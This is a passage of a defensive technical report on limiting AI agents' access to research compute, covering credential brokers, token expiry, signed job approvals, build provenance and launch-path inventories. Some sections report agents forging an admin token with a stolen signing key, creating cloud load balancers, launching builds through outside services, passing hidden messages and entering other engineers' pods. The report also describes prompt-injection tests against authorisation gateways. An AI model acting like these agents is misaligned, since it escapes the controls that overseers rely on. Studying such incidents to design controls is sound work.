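A credential broker is a service outside the agent's sandbox that holds credentials and uses them for the agent. In *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), the agent refers to a secret by name, and a gateway inserts the real value only after authorising the call. The agent's machine has no long-lived credentials, so if someone tricks the agent into printing everything it can read, the output will include the secrets' names but not their values.

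A broker keeps the agent from taking credentials away, but the agent can still misuse them by asking the broker to do anything the policy allows. The company must also close other paths to the same services. Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in shell, file and web tools left on, and the model performed the sensitive action through those tools without ever calling the gateway. Research clusters have a further gap, because a job that the broker submits runs under the job's own service account, with whatever secrets the job specification attaches.

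### How long a leaked token is useful

Suppose a token lasts L minutes and leaks t minutes after the issuer signs it. Whoever finds it has L − t minutes to use it. For a one-hour token, that is at most 60 minutes, and the average is 30 if the leak is equally likely at any moment of the hour. In practice, the average may be longer, because a program that prints its settings when it starts will leak a token that is almost new.

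An average of 30 minutes isn't short for software. At 10 gigabits per second, copying a one-terabyte checkpoint takes about 13 minutes.

Revocation helps if it is fast. If responders revoke a token d minutes after it leaks, it stays usable for d minutes or its remaining lifetime, whichever is shorter. If the leak happens at a random moment in the token's total lifetime of L minutes, the average exposure is d − d²/(2L) minutes.

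| Time from leak to revocation | Longest exposure | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No revocation | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 28.1 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 16.7 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

Revoking a one-hour token 45 minutes after it leaks shortens the average exposure by less than 2 minutes, because most leaked tokens have expired by then. A 5-minute token that is never revoked is exposed for 2.5 minutes on average, which is less than for a one-hour token that a response team revokes within 5 minutes. However, 5-minute tokens require the issuer to create 12 times as many, and agents stop working soon after the issuer fails.

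These figures apply only if revocation takes effect everywhere at once, which requires every service to check for revoked tokens. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a kill switch that their system checks before authorising each action, so stopping an agent takes effect from its next action. They warn that the check must be quick because every request waits for it, and that operators will hesitate to use a slow one.

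Token exchange can lengthen the exposure. The standard doesn't tie the new token's lifetime to the old one's, and revoking the old token doesn't automatically revoke the new one. If a token leaks as soon as it is issued and an attacker exchanges it just before it expires, the attacker could have 120 minutes of access, and further exchanges could add more. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server doesn't authenticate the party requesting an exchange, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. The authorisation server should require that authentication and should never let a new token outlast the one it came from. The sub-agent's token in the example therefore expires at 11:00, although the server issued it at 10:20.

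### The aiAuthZ evaluation

Kodathala's system, aiAuthZ, goes further than a delegated token by tying each action to a recent message from a person. The user's software marks every message with an HMAC, a code computed from the message and a secret key that the user and the gateway share. The code covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, a single-use number and the time. The gateway rejects messages that are more than 300 seconds old or that reuse a number. The agent must then quote the latest verified message in each tool call, and the gateway applies that user's permissions. The gateway also checks details such as file paths, web addresses and recipients, limits how often the agent may use each tool, and records its decisions in a log that makes later edits detectable.

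The main test used 15 models and eight attack scenarios based on incidents in *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents. Typically, someone without authority tries to get the agent to do something only its owner may request. Each model faced each scenario five times, and Kodathala counted the model as making the dangerous call if it did so even once. One model refused all eight attacks, the most expensive model refused half, and the weakest of the fully tested models refused 38%. The models made the dangerous call in 44 of 116 combinations of model and scenario. The gateway blocked all 44, and each decision added at most 0.03 milliseconds.

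The perfect score is less impressive because Kodathala had registered the caller as a non-owner, and the policy barred non-owners from exactly the tools the attacks needed. Kodathala acknowledges that this makes blocking automatic, and says the benefit is getting the same result whichever model is behind the gateway.

A comparison on nine of the original cases gives better evidence about identity. The full system blocked all nine. A design that checked only the details of each action blocked four, since it couldn't distinguish a non-owner from an owner making the same request. A design with only delegation tokens blocked none, because it had no rules about what the holder could do. Kodathala rebuilt the policy logic of these two designs and did not run the original products.

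In another test, on simulated banking tasks, the agent read material containing a hidden instruction while working for its proper user. The gateway blocked all seven payments and other actions that served the attacker. It used a list of known payees to do this, because the agent was acting under the user's genuine identity throughout. Even without a defence, none of the attacks had succeeded against these two models. The list also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient, which lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%.

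For the engineer and agent in the example, the banking test is more relevant. The agent's task really does come from the engineer, so identity alone won't stop the agent from submitting something the engineer never intended. The design also assumes a person is available to send messages. An agent that works overnight would need the last message to remain valid for many hours, which weakens the link to a human decision. The gateway also has a copy of every user's secret key, so anyone who controls the gateway can produce messages in any user's name.

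### When nobody can list the actions in advance

Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for a company that sells controls for agents, argue that identity isn't enough for an agent, however good its credential. An engineer can read a conventional service's code, list every call it might make, and grant permission for exactly those calls. An agent's model chooses its actions and their details as it runs. Proof of which workload is calling doesn't establish whether it should be allowed to do something the policy's writers didn't foresee.

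During training runs in May 2026, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in a package service, using credentials the company had given them to fetch software packages. According to OpenAI, the agents needed no security flaw to build this message board. The credentials were genuine, and a policy author seems unlikely to have thought of forbidding this use.

Oswal and Cadeddu's system decides on each action separately and refuses by default. The agent requests permission before every action. If no rule covers the action, the system refuses it and records the attempt, and an operator can then write a rule. This means nobody has to predict everything that agents will attempt. The drawbacks are a delay on every request, an extra program beside each workload, and agents that stop when the permission service fails. The paper reports private pilots but no measured results, so it is unclear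 how many refusals a busy research group would tolerate.

Checking actions one at a time can miss harmful combinations. *Bounded Agents* points out that a token allowing an agent to read documents and send email does not prevent it from emailing those documents to an outsider. The paper's system keeps a history of each session and refuses prohibited combinations of actions.

Submitting a job is even harder to judge, because that single action can contain an arbitrary program. A gateway can read the number of GPUs and the image hash in the request, but it can't easily determine what the code will do. Someone has to approve the particular job, and the cluster has to check that approval.

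An agent's name may also stay the same while the agent behind it changes. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated attacks between organisations whose agents had individual certificates. When they replaced an agent's model, its key and certificate didn't change, and the identity checks stopped none of the attacks. Comparing the running model with an approved record stopped all of them. In attacks that changed an agent's standing instructions, checking those instructions raised the share stopped from 27% with no defences to 100%. With every check on, the system contained 84% of attacks overall, up from 43%. These were simple comparisons inside one simulated process, where nobody could falsify the reported model, so a real deployment would need stronger evidence. A company can at least record the model version and a hash of the instructions when it issues a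 session identity.

### Standards still in progress

The IETF has approved the two OAuth standards for token exchange and signed proofs, and a company can build on them. Work aimed specifically at agents is less advanced.

The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published a concept paper on agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the paper has five areas of focus but no guidance on implementation. They also list an AI Agent Standards Initiative that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began in February.

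Otsuka and colleagues describe AIMS, a draft architecture for agents that combines existing standards and covers agents' credentials and lifecycle, from creation to removal. When they wrote, it was an individual submission to the IETF's WIMSE group, and its security sections were unfinished.

Two other individual drafts deal with delegation. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one consistent way to name the actor and its type across several kinds of token, which would prevent mix-ups like the reversed fields in Red Hat's demonstration. The April version expired on 29 October. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) covers the longer chains that form when agents start other agents. The June draft defines six ways to record a chain, which differ in how much of the chain a token discloses and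 whether a service can verify it. Anyone can submit an individual draft, so neither document is evidence that the IETF agrees with it. A company that needs delegation chains now should expect to change its format later.

### Custody of the signing key

Every token described in this section can be trusted only while its signing key stays secret. Anyone who can read the private key behind `issuer.lab.example` can forge a token for any engineer and any agent, with any rights and any expiry date. The cluster would accept the token and log the request under an engineer and a session that had nothing to do with it. Giving each agent its own identity doesn't prevent this, because the forger can choose whichever identity is most useful.

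According to OpenAI, agents in the July 2026 incident obtained an internal service's signing key and made an administrator token that the service accepted.

The usual protection is a non-exportable key. The company generates it inside a hardware security module, a device that signs data on request and never releases the key, or inside a cloud service that works the same way. An intruder who takes over the issuer can request signatures while the access lasts, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. Oswal and Cadeddu keep the keys for their system's records in such a cloud service. They concede that an operator with access to both the records and the signing function could still rewrite the records and sign them again.

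A hardware module will normally sign whatever an authorised caller sends it, so the company also has to limit who can call it, which a separate signing service can do. The service checks the engineer's and the agent's credentials, builds the token itself rather than signing one it is sent, and refuses any lifetime longer than an hour. It should run on its own machines, with administrators who don't run research jobs. Services that only check tokens need just the public key, which can't sign new ones. HMAC systems such as aiAuthZ lack this protection because any party that can check a message can also forge one.

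Rotation, the regular replacement of the signing key, limits how long a stolen copy works. The issuer publishes the new public key alongside the old one, then starts signing with the new private key. After an hour, when the last of the old tokens has expired, the verifiers stop accepting the old key. With rotation every 30 days, a key stolen at a random moment remains useful for 15 days on average, compared with half an hour for a one-hour token. If the company discovers the theft, it should make verifiers drop the key immediately. Every agent and job then needs a new token at the same moment, so this emergency replacement is worth rehearsing.

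An issuance log can help detect forgeries that a signature check can't. The signing service records the serial number, subject, actor, rights and expiry time of every token it issues, and the cluster records the serial number of every token it accepts. If a token with a valid signature has no matching entry in the issuance log, someone made it outside the proper process. The company can also compare the hardware module's count of signatures with the number of log entries to detect anyone using the module directly. Both comparisons detect forgeries only after the fact unless the cluster checks the log before it accepts a token, and both fail if the forger can add entries to the log.

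Infrastructure configuration may include the list of public keys that the cluster accepts. An agent with permission to edit that configuration could add its own key to the list, so protecting the private key isn't enough. Changes to the list should require approval from the team that runs the issuer, and neither that team nor any agent should be able to delete entries from the issuance log.

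## Signed job specifications tied to an approved request

The delegated token identifies the agent and the engineer, but the cluster still has to check that a colleague approved this particular job. An approval is often just a comment on a ticket, such as "fine to run the evaluation". Nothing connects that comment to the specification the agent later submits, which could name another checkpoint or ten times as many GPUs. The colleague can instead sign a hash of the specification, and the cluster can refuse any job whose specification hash doesn't match a signed approval.

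### From specification to signed approval

Two files can request the same job and still have different hashes, for instance because they list the fields in a different order or because one gives the time limit in hours and the other in seconds. The company therefore needs a canonical form, a set of rules for field order, spacing, units and default values that leaves only one way to write each job. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) points out that without such rules it can also be unclear what someone authorised. If a file gives the GPU count twice, the approval screen might read the first number and the cluster the second, so the rules should reject that file.

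In canonical form, the example job might look like this (with line breaks added for reading):

```json
{
  "args": ["--suite=reasoning-v3", "--seed=7"],
  "checkpoint": "sha256:41be…",
  "data": "sha256:c07d…",
  "gpus_per_pod": 8,
  "identity": "evals/eval-runner",
  "image": "registry.lab.example/eval@sha256:9f2c…",
  "max_seconds": 21600,
  "network": ["storage.lab.example"],
  "pods": 8
}
```

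A service hashes this text and shows the job to the colleague, who signs an approval that contains the hash:

```json
{
  "approver": "engineer-42@lab.example",
  "expires": 1791381600,
  "max_gpu_hours": 384,
  "nonce": "apr-77310",
  "not_before": 1791367200,
  "on_behalf_of": "engineer-17@lab.example",
  "requester": "agent/coder/session-9034",
  "spec_hash": "sha256:5d90…"
}
```

The job may start between 10:00 and 14:00. The nonce is a number that works only once, so the agent can't use one approval to run the evaluation five times. The GPU-hour limit is needed even though the hash covers the number of GPUs and the time limit, because some schedulers restart a failed job with a fresh time limit. A second 6-hour attempt would use another 384 GPU-hours.

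### The check at admission

When the agent submits the job, the admission check applies this rule:

```text
admit(spec, approval, sender):
    require signature on approval is valid for a trusted approver
    require approval.approver != approval.on_behalf_of
    require sender == (approval.requester, approval.on_behalf_of)
    require hash(canonical(spec)) == approval.spec_hash
    require gpu_hours(spec) <= approval.max_gpu_hours
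    require approval.not_before <= now <= approval.expires
    in one step:
        require approval.nonce is not in used_numbers
        add approval.nonce to used_numbers
    accept the job
```

The second line stops engineer 17 from approving a job that their own agent submitted. The engineer's approval would show that one person knew about the job. A colleague's approval also protects against the engineer's mistakes and against anyone who has taken over the engineer's account.

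The check has to look up the nonce and record it in a single step, or two copies of the job that arrive together could both pass. The signed text also has to include the nonce and the times. Otherwise, as Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández explain, someone could attach a fresh nonce to an old approval. The list of used nonces stays short because the service can drop each one when its approval expires.

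On Kubernetes, the company can enforce this rule with a separate service that the API server calls for every new job. Slurm lets administrators add a plugin that examines each job when it arrives. In both cases, neither submitters nor their agents should be able to change the rule or the list of trusted approvers.

### The example job, field by field

Some fields describe what should happen later, and the admission check can't enforce those by itself.

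| Field | What the approver agrees to | What enforces it after admission |
|---|---|---|
| Image | One exact set of program files | The machine, which compares the downloaded files with the hash |
| Arguments | One test suite and one random seed | The program in the image |
| Checkpoint | One exact copy of the weights | The storage service, if it checks the approved hash |
| Data | One exact set of test questions | The storage service, in the same way |
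| Pods, GPUs and seconds | 64 GPUs for 6 hours, or 384 GPU-hours | The control plane and the kubelet |
| Identity | The permissions of one service account | Each service that the job calls |
| Network | The storage service and no internet access | Network rules outside the job |

Hashing a one-terabyte checkpoint for every request would be slow. The training job can instead hash each file once when it saves the checkpoint, and the specification can contain a single hash of the list of file hashes.

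The identity field is weaker than the image field because it is only a name. If an administrator gives `eval-runner` access to more data after the colleague has signed, the hash stays the same and the job gets the extra access. A short expiry reduces this risk, as does requiring separate review of changes to the account's permissions.

The service that writes SPIRE's registration entries can also copy the image hash from the approved specification, so the submitter no longer chooses it alone.

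### Changes that the hash catches or misses

| Change after approval | Does the comparison catch it? | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an argument, the GPU count or the service account | Yes | No further step |
| Someone moves an image tag to a different image | No | Naming the image by its hash |
| Someone edits settings that the program fetches at start-up | No | Putting the settings or their hash in the specification |
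| The cluster fills in fields that the specification left out | Yes, as a false alarm | Filling in the signed version the same way before comparing |
| An admission check adds a setting or a second program | Only if the comparison runs afterwards | Running the comparison last |
| Someone edits the job after admission | No | Checking edits as well as new jobs |

Kyverno, an open-source program that enforces rules on what a Kubernetes cluster accepts, can already compare a submitted file with a signed one. In an example from Kyverno's *Validate Rules*, changing one label from "europe" to "asia" makes the cluster refuse the file, and the error message shows the difference.

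Image tags are a simple case, because Kubernetes also accepts an image's hash, which it calls a digest. Kyverno can replace the tag of a signed image with its hash at admission, but somebody may have moved the tag after the colleague signed, so the hash should be in the specification before anyone approves it.

Settings fetched at start-up are harder to deal with. Kubernetes jobs often read them from a ConfigMap, which the cluster stores separately from the job. Sigstore's *Example k8s admission controller for k8s manifest verification* demonstrates a check that refuses an unsigned ConfigMap. The check covers only namespaces with a particular label, so agents shouldn't be able to edit namespace labels. A signature doesn't tie the ConfigMap to a particular job, and an older signed version with the same name would pass. It is safer to put a hash of the settings in the specification and have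 the approved image check the settings against it before using them. Many research programs also download scripts or packages when they start. The company can build these into the image and use network limits to block other downloads.

Fields added by the cluster cause the opposite problem, because they can make the comparison fail when nobody has done anything wrong. Kyverno can account for these fields with a dry run, in which the cluster processes the signed file without starting anything, or an administrator can list fields that may differ. The sample policy in Kyverno's *Verify Manifest Integrity* allows the number of copies of a program to differ so that other teams can adjust it. That is reasonable for a web service, but in the example job the number of pods determines how many GPUs the job uses. Raising the number of pods from 8 to 80 would increase usage from 384 GPU-hours to 3,840,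 and only the limit in the approval would catch the change. The sample policy also runs in audit mode, which reports mismatches without blocking them, so a company that copies it has to turn on enforcement.

The rule has to apply to edits as well as new jobs, because Kubernetes lets an account with the right permission change the number of pods in a job that is already running. IBM Research's *IBM boosts software supply chain security with signature-based Kubernetes verification* describes how the manifest-signing tool that Kyverno uses can also compare what is on the cluster with the signed file later. Sigstore (2022) released version 0.3.0 of that tool with a warning that it was not ready for production use. Later versions exist, but a company should test the current one carefully before making every job depend on it.

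A company can avoid much of this by having people approve the short specification above and having a trusted service generate the full Kubernetes job from it. Nobody then has to sign fields they don't recognise. However, the service can submit any job, so its code needs as much protection as the admission check.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google runs a check of this kind on Borg, its internal cluster system. Google (2019) first described it publicly, as a defence against insider risk, which includes malicious employees and outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) described its use as recently as November 2025. The details here come from Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which Google last updated in May 2024.

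Every service on Borg has a policy that lists what may run under the service's identity. By default, the policy has three requirements:

- The code must be auditable. A signed record from the build system traces the program back to readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code must come from a specified place in Google's source repository, which generally means that an engineer other than its author has reviewed it.
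- The configuration must go through the same review as the code, so nobody can change a command-line argument on their own.

The policy is itself code, and changing it requires a review. Services without access to sensitive data may have a looser policy or none.

Borg's central controller also issues the certificates that jobs use to identify themselves to other services. When someone submits a job, the controller checks it against the policy for the identity the job requests, even if the submitter has permission to run jobs under that identity. The controller issues the certificate and starts the job only if the job passes. This feature is useful to copy because it makes the identity depend on the check. A program that started some other way would have no certificate to show the storage service.

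Google Cloud calls this deploy-time enforcement. The other mode, continuous validation, runs at least once a day and looks for running jobs that don't meet the current policy, for example because the policy has changed since they started. It notifies the service's owners but doesn't stop the job. A service with a good enough reason can opt out of deploy-time enforcement, but continuous validation still covers it.

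In an emergency, a developer can override the block by setting a flag and giving a justification. The system logs the job with a snapshot of its code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the identity. The override is sensible for an outage at night, when waiting for a review could do more harm than running unreviewed code. It is riskier with agents, because an agent that can set the flag can also write a plausible justification. A company that copies the design should let only on-call staff use the override.

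The policy in this system covers an identity, whereas the signed approval described above covers a single run. Any number of jobs can use the same reviewed code and configuration, and Borg limits their resource use through quotas. This suits services that run for months and change through code review better than it suits research. Google Cloud makes an exception for "iterative development of machine learning code", where it replaces human review before deployment with other controls that it doesn't describe. The example evaluation may well fall under this exception, so Google's experience is good evidence that such a check can work for hundreds of thousands of production jobs, but not that it works for research jobs.

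### Image signatures and build provenance

A company without Google's internal tools can assemble something similar from open-source parts. The first is an image signature, which shows that the holder of a particular key signed the image's hash. The Kubernetes documentation describes an admission check that verifies such signatures. A signature's value as evidence depends on when the company uses the key. If the build system automatically signs every image it builds, the signature on an agent's image shows only that the image came from that system.

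Build provenance adds a record of which source code went into the image and how the build ran. The main standard for it is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which incorporates key ideas from Google's system. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero:

| Level | What it requires | How hard it is to forge the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build ran | Trivial |
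| 2 | A hosted build service that signs the record | Takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | A hardened service that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Requires exploiting a vulnerability beyond most attackers |

Level 2 works partly by deterrence, since employees who tamper with a record risk losing their jobs. An AI agent doesn't face that risk in any ordinary sense. Agents also write build steps as part of their normal work, so a company that has them do this needs level 3, where build steps can't reach the signing key.

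The cluster verifies an image by checking the signature on the record, the build service's identity, the image's hash, the source repository and the build's parameters. SLSA advises verifiers to reject any parameter they don't recognise. It also warns that level 3 doesn't protect against a malicious insider who controls the build service.

SLSA's instructions for these checks assume an attacker who can start builds and publish images but can't write to the source repository. Agents that do engineering work often have write access, so the record will correctly show that an image came from the company's own source code even if an agent added harmful code to it. SLSA version 1.2 added a separate set of levels for how a company controls its source code, and these matter at least as much for agents as the build levels do.

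The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and Kyverno, advises treating a change written by an agent like one from any untrusted contributor, with mandatory human review and no self-approval. The agent proposes a change to a file that describes what should run, a person merges it, and a separate program applies only merged changes. The agent never instructs that program directly. A company could adopt this for jobs by keeping job specifications in a repository, although a merge by itself has no GPU-hour limit, expiry time or nonce.

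### Identity, request and execution

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández distinguish three kinds of binding, meaning three facts that a system might prove about an action:

- Identity binding shows who is asking. In the example, the agent's token proves that the request comes from `agent/coder/session-9034`.
- Request binding shows that a rule or a person authorised this exact request. The colleague's signature on the hash does this.
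- Execution binding shows that what runs is what somebody authorised. Neither the token nor the approval can prove this about the program on the 64 GPUs.

Checking a signed job specification before the program starts can't show what the program does afterwards. That requires evidence from the moment of execution, such as hardware attestation or a signed receipt for what ran. Conditions can also change between the check and the start of the job, for example if someone opens the evaluation pool to the internet.

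Their formal model uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. The agent publishes a statement x and keeps the supporting facts w private:

x = (agent's identifier, hash of the request, hash of the context, policy version, nonce, time)

The proof is valid only if the agent holds the secret behind its identifier, the private request and context match their hashes, and the request, context and agent's private attributes together satisfy the policy. Changing any part of x invalidates the proof, so nobody can transfer it to another agent, request or policy.

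The proof of concept covers part of this model:

| Property | State in the proof of concept |
|---|---|
| The proof belongs to one agent | Working |
| The proof belongs to one request | Working for a whole plan, but not for separate actions and resources |
| The agent's attributes stay private | Working, under the proof system's assumptions |
| Nobody can reuse the proof | Working, through a list kept by the gateway |
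| The proof belongs to one policy version | Partial |
| The proof belongs to one context | Not built |
| The approved request is what runs | Not built |

Creating a proof took about 352 milliseconds and checking it about 309, including software startup. No independent expert has audited the cryptography, and the full security proofs are left for future work.

The distinction between the bindings is more useful to an AI company than the zero-knowledge method. The method helps when the verifier must not see the request or the agent's attributes, as might happen between two companies. Inside one company, the admission check has to read the specification anyway, and an ordinary signature binds the request more simply. Either way, a valid proof shows only that the request satisfies the written policy, which may be wrong.

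### Authenticated Workflows

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) applies request binding to every call an agent makes. The agent signs each call's arguments together with the identifier of a policy. The receiving service checks the signature, retrieves the policy, and lets the call through only if both the policy and its own rules allow it. The design doesn't permit overrides, so in an emergency administrators create a group with a time limit. This approach is stricter than Google's flag.

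In this design, the caller signs, so a valid signature proves that the agent made the request and that nobody altered it, but not that someone else agreed to it. The design can add that approval as an earlier step that produces a signed statement when it finishes, which other policies can then require. For example, the storage service could refuse to release the checkpoint without a signed statement that a colleague had approved the run.

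Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system stopped every attack in 174 test cases and blocked no legitimate call. They wrote the tests themselves, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, a company in this field. The result also assumes that the software containing the checks can't be changed and that agents can't bypass it. This may hold for an office assistant, but engineers and agents on a research cluster often change such software. Rajagopalan and Rao reply that the service receiving each call also checks it independently, which limits the damage as long as agents can't change that service too.

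The cryptography adds very little delay, far less than the time people take to decide whether to approve a request. Signing a call takes about 0.1 milliseconds and checking the signature takes slightly less, so a cluster could check 1,000 approvals in about a tenth of a second.

### What the approver understood

A signature shows that someone with the colleague's key approved a hash, but not that the colleague read the specification, let alone understood the code in the image.

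Nobody can judge a job from a hash, so the approver relies on what the approval screen shows. The screen should take its contents from the canonical specification, not the agent's summary of it. It can also highlight what has changed since the last approved job of the same kind. If only the checkpoint has changed, the approver has one line to consider instead of nine. If the image has changed, the screen can link to the code changes behind the new hash.

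The approver's key needs the same protection as a token issuer's key. Each signature should also require a physical action, such as touching a security key, because an agent working in the approver's session might otherwise be able to approve jobs in the approver's name.

Even with a good screen, approvers may stop paying attention when nearly every request is fine. If one job in 1,000 deserves refusal and a reviewer handles 70 jobs a day, the reviewer will see a bad one about every 14 working days. A company can measure attention by occasionally submitting a request with a deliberate fault, such as an unexplained change of checkpoint, and recording how often reviewers refuse it. That refusal rate is better evidence that reviewers understand what they are approving than any number of valid signatures.

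### Approving every job, or templates and budgets

Instead of reviewing every job, a reviewer can approve a template that fixes some fields and allows a range of values in others. A template for evaluations might fix the image, identity and network access, and allow any of 12 test suites, any checkpoint on the team's list, up to 64 GPUs and up to 6 hours. A budget limits the total across jobs, say to 2,000 GPU-hours a week. The admission check compares a hash of the fixed fields with the approved one, checks that the other fields have allowed values, and subtracts the job's GPU-hours from the budget.

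The difference in reviewer time is large. The table below is for 1,000 jobs a day, with each reviewer spending up to 6 hours a day on reviews. With templates, each job that doesn't fit one takes 15 minutes to review, and each of the 40 templates gets an hour of review every 20 working days. All these times are assumed, not measured.

| Scheme | Reviewer hours per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
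| Every job, 1 minute each | 16.7 | 2.8 |
| Every job, 5 minutes each | 83.3 | 13.9 |
| Every job, 15 minutes each | 250 | 41.7 |
| Templates cover 95% of jobs | 14.5 | 2.4 |
| Templates cover 80% of jobs | 52 | 8.7 |

One minute is enough to read the nine fields but not the code. Templates take less time than a 5-minute review of every job if fewer than about 325 of the 1,000 jobs need individual attention. A company with many agents may have far more than 1,000 jobs. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents launched one job a day, 5-minute reviews would occupy about 417 people.

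Templates also make better use of reviewers' attention, since a reviewer can spend an hour on a template but not on each job that uses it. The weakness is that nobody reviews the individual jobs. A budget of 2,000 GPU-hours is enough for 200 of the 10-GPU-hour jobs that worry Redwood Research.

The fields a template leaves open therefore need to be narrow. Approving a template that accepts any script means approving every program that can be written as a script. SLSA's advice on build parameters also works for jobs. It recommends allowing a range only if every value in it is safe, and keeping lists of commands in reviewed source files because they change too often to check one by one.

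Research code is the difficult case, because it can change several times a day and agents write much of it. A company could allow unreviewed code in jobs that have no access to unreleased weights, sensitive data or the internet. Google similarly allows development jobs without sensitive data to run with fewer controls. Jobs that load an unreleased checkpoint would need a reviewed image or individual approval. This requirement would slow some legitimate research, and how much depends on how many experiments need the newest weights.

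Anyone who can edit a template can in effect approve every job that uses it. If 40 templates cover 950 jobs a day, a careless change to one affects about 24 jobs a day on average. Agents can usefully propose template changes, but two people should approve each change, and neither should be the engineer whose agent proposed it.

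## Finding and stopping jobs that skipped the check

Approvals, templates and budgets limit only the jobs that go through the admission check. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the general requirement, complete mediation, under which a system must check every access to every protected object. A cluster's protected objects include its GPUs, so every way of starting a program on them has to go through a check.

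The principle also applies during start-up, repairs and maintenance, when administrators often work outside the usual process. And a system that stores the result of a check must update it when someone's permission changes. The admission check runs only once and its result is not updated, so the example evaluation keeps its 64 GPUs for 6 hours even if the colleague withdraws the approval after 10 minutes. A company therefore needs a way to find and stop running jobs, including those that passed the check.

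### An inventory of launch paths

The first step is to list every way a program can get computing time and assign an owner to each. The last column of this table shows what a monitor would find if it traced each GPU process back to a job.

| Path | Owner | Control that closes or records it | What the trace finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A process started directly on a machine | Cluster operations | Few administrators, no direct logins, a record of every administrator session | A process with no job |
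| A session opened inside a running job | The team that runs the job | A separate permission to open sessions, and a log entry naming whoever opened each one | The approved job |
| A worker pool or notebook that accepts new tasks | The team that runs the pool | A login for every user, a log of every task, an end date for the pool | The pool's job |
| A build runner | Developer tools | No GPUs by default, time limits, a link from each build to a code change | A build, or nothing if the runner is outside the cluster |
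| A machine created through a cloud account | The cloud account's administrators | One service with permission to create machines, checked against the provider's bill | Nothing, until someone adds the machine to the inventory |
| Spare capacity on inference servers | The team that serves models | A credential and quota for each caller, and a fixed list of models | The inference service |

**Processes started on a machine.** The Kubernetes API server applies the admission check and writes the audit log, but there are other ways to start a program. The Kubernetes documentation lists four that administrators should protect: the files from which a machine's kubelet starts pods on its own, the kubelet's network interface, the database behind the API server, and the local connection used to start containers on each machine. Using any of them should require administrative rights on a machine, or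 keys and permissions that a job submitter doesn't need.

Administrators can disable the kubelet's file mechanism on machines that don't need it, and let only the API server and backup tools reach the database. They should also confirm that the kubelet requires authentication. It accepts anonymous requests by default, although most Kubernetes providers change this.

Pods that a kubelet starts from its own files have a legitimate use. Kubernetes' *Static Pods* (2026) explains that they can start the control plane before there is an API server. The kubelet runs such a pod even if the pod fails the admission check, and the control plane's list may not include it, so the company also needs monitoring software on the machines. Kubernetes does not let these pods use a service account or a stored secret, which makes it harder for them to get a checkpoint from the storage service. They can still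 read files on the machine, so jobs should delete their local copies of checkpoints when they finish.

On Slurm clusters, the equivalent risk is an engineer or agent logging in to a machine without having a job there. Slurm has an optional module that refuses these logins. If the user does have a job on the machine, the module makes the login session part of that job, so the session counts towards the job's usage and ends with it. The module always admits the root administrator. If a user has several jobs on the machine and the module can't determine which one a session belongs to, it picks the newest by default, so the session may be recorded under the wrong job. Customers of CoreWeave, a cloud provider that rents out GPUs, have to set up the module themselves. In recent versions of CoreWeave's Slurm product, machines accept direct logins until the customer sets it up.

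Engineers open sessions inside running jobs to debug misbehaving programs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that found a resource missing and began opening sessions in the same engineer's other running pods without a good reason. It also tried to enter other employees' pods but failed. OpenAI rated the case as low severity. The case came from a replay of earlier work, in which a new monitor missed it. Every pod the agent entered was running under an already accepted identity.

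**Worker pools and notebooks.** A worker pool is a set of programs that stay running and accept tasks as they arrive, which saves the time of starting a job for each task. A notebook works in much the same way for one person, running each piece of code as it is entered. The cluster checks a pool when it starts, but the tasks sent to the pool later don't go through that check. Ray is a widely used system of this type. Its guidance, *Security*, says that Ray runs whatever code it receives and does not isolate jobs on the same Ray cluster from one another. Since version 2.52.0, Ray can require a token from anyone who connects, but companies still need to run separate Ray clusters to isolate jobs. The simplest policy is to run one pool for each approved request and shut it down when the request expires.

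**Build runners** turn source code into program images, and they execute instructions from the code they are building. *Your Space is My Zone*, a 2026 study of public platforms that host AI applications, found cryptocurrency-mining code in 43 applications, 42 of them on Hugging Face, and found that some began mining while the platform was still building the image. A check on finished applications would have come too late to prevent that. These applications came from outsiders seeking free computing power, but agents can use the same path. During the July incident, one of OpenAI's agents ran a small program through Hugging Face's build system by proposing a code change. The build ran even though Hugging Face never merged the change.

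**Cloud accounts.** Agents in that incident also obtained credentials for OpenAI's public cloud account and created load balancers there, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI then added controls that prevent anyone from creating internet-facing load balancers. Permission to create GPU machines needs similar restrictions, because a new machine won't appear in any report from the existing cluster. It will appear on the provider's bill, but possibly not until the next day.

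**Inference servers.** A company that serves models to customers has machines that are partly idle at night. If it lends them to research, the research jobs should go through the same scheduler and admission check as any other job. However, an agent may not need to launch a job, since it can send requests to a model that is already loaded. To control this, the company can limit how much text the model processes for each caller, and compare the total the server processed with the sum for all known callers.

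### Matching GPU time to approved requests

Some programs will get past even a careful inventory, so the company also needs to check what its machines are running. It can do this through reconciliation, which means comparing two independent records of the same thing. Here, the records are the list of programs the machines report as running and the list of approved requests.

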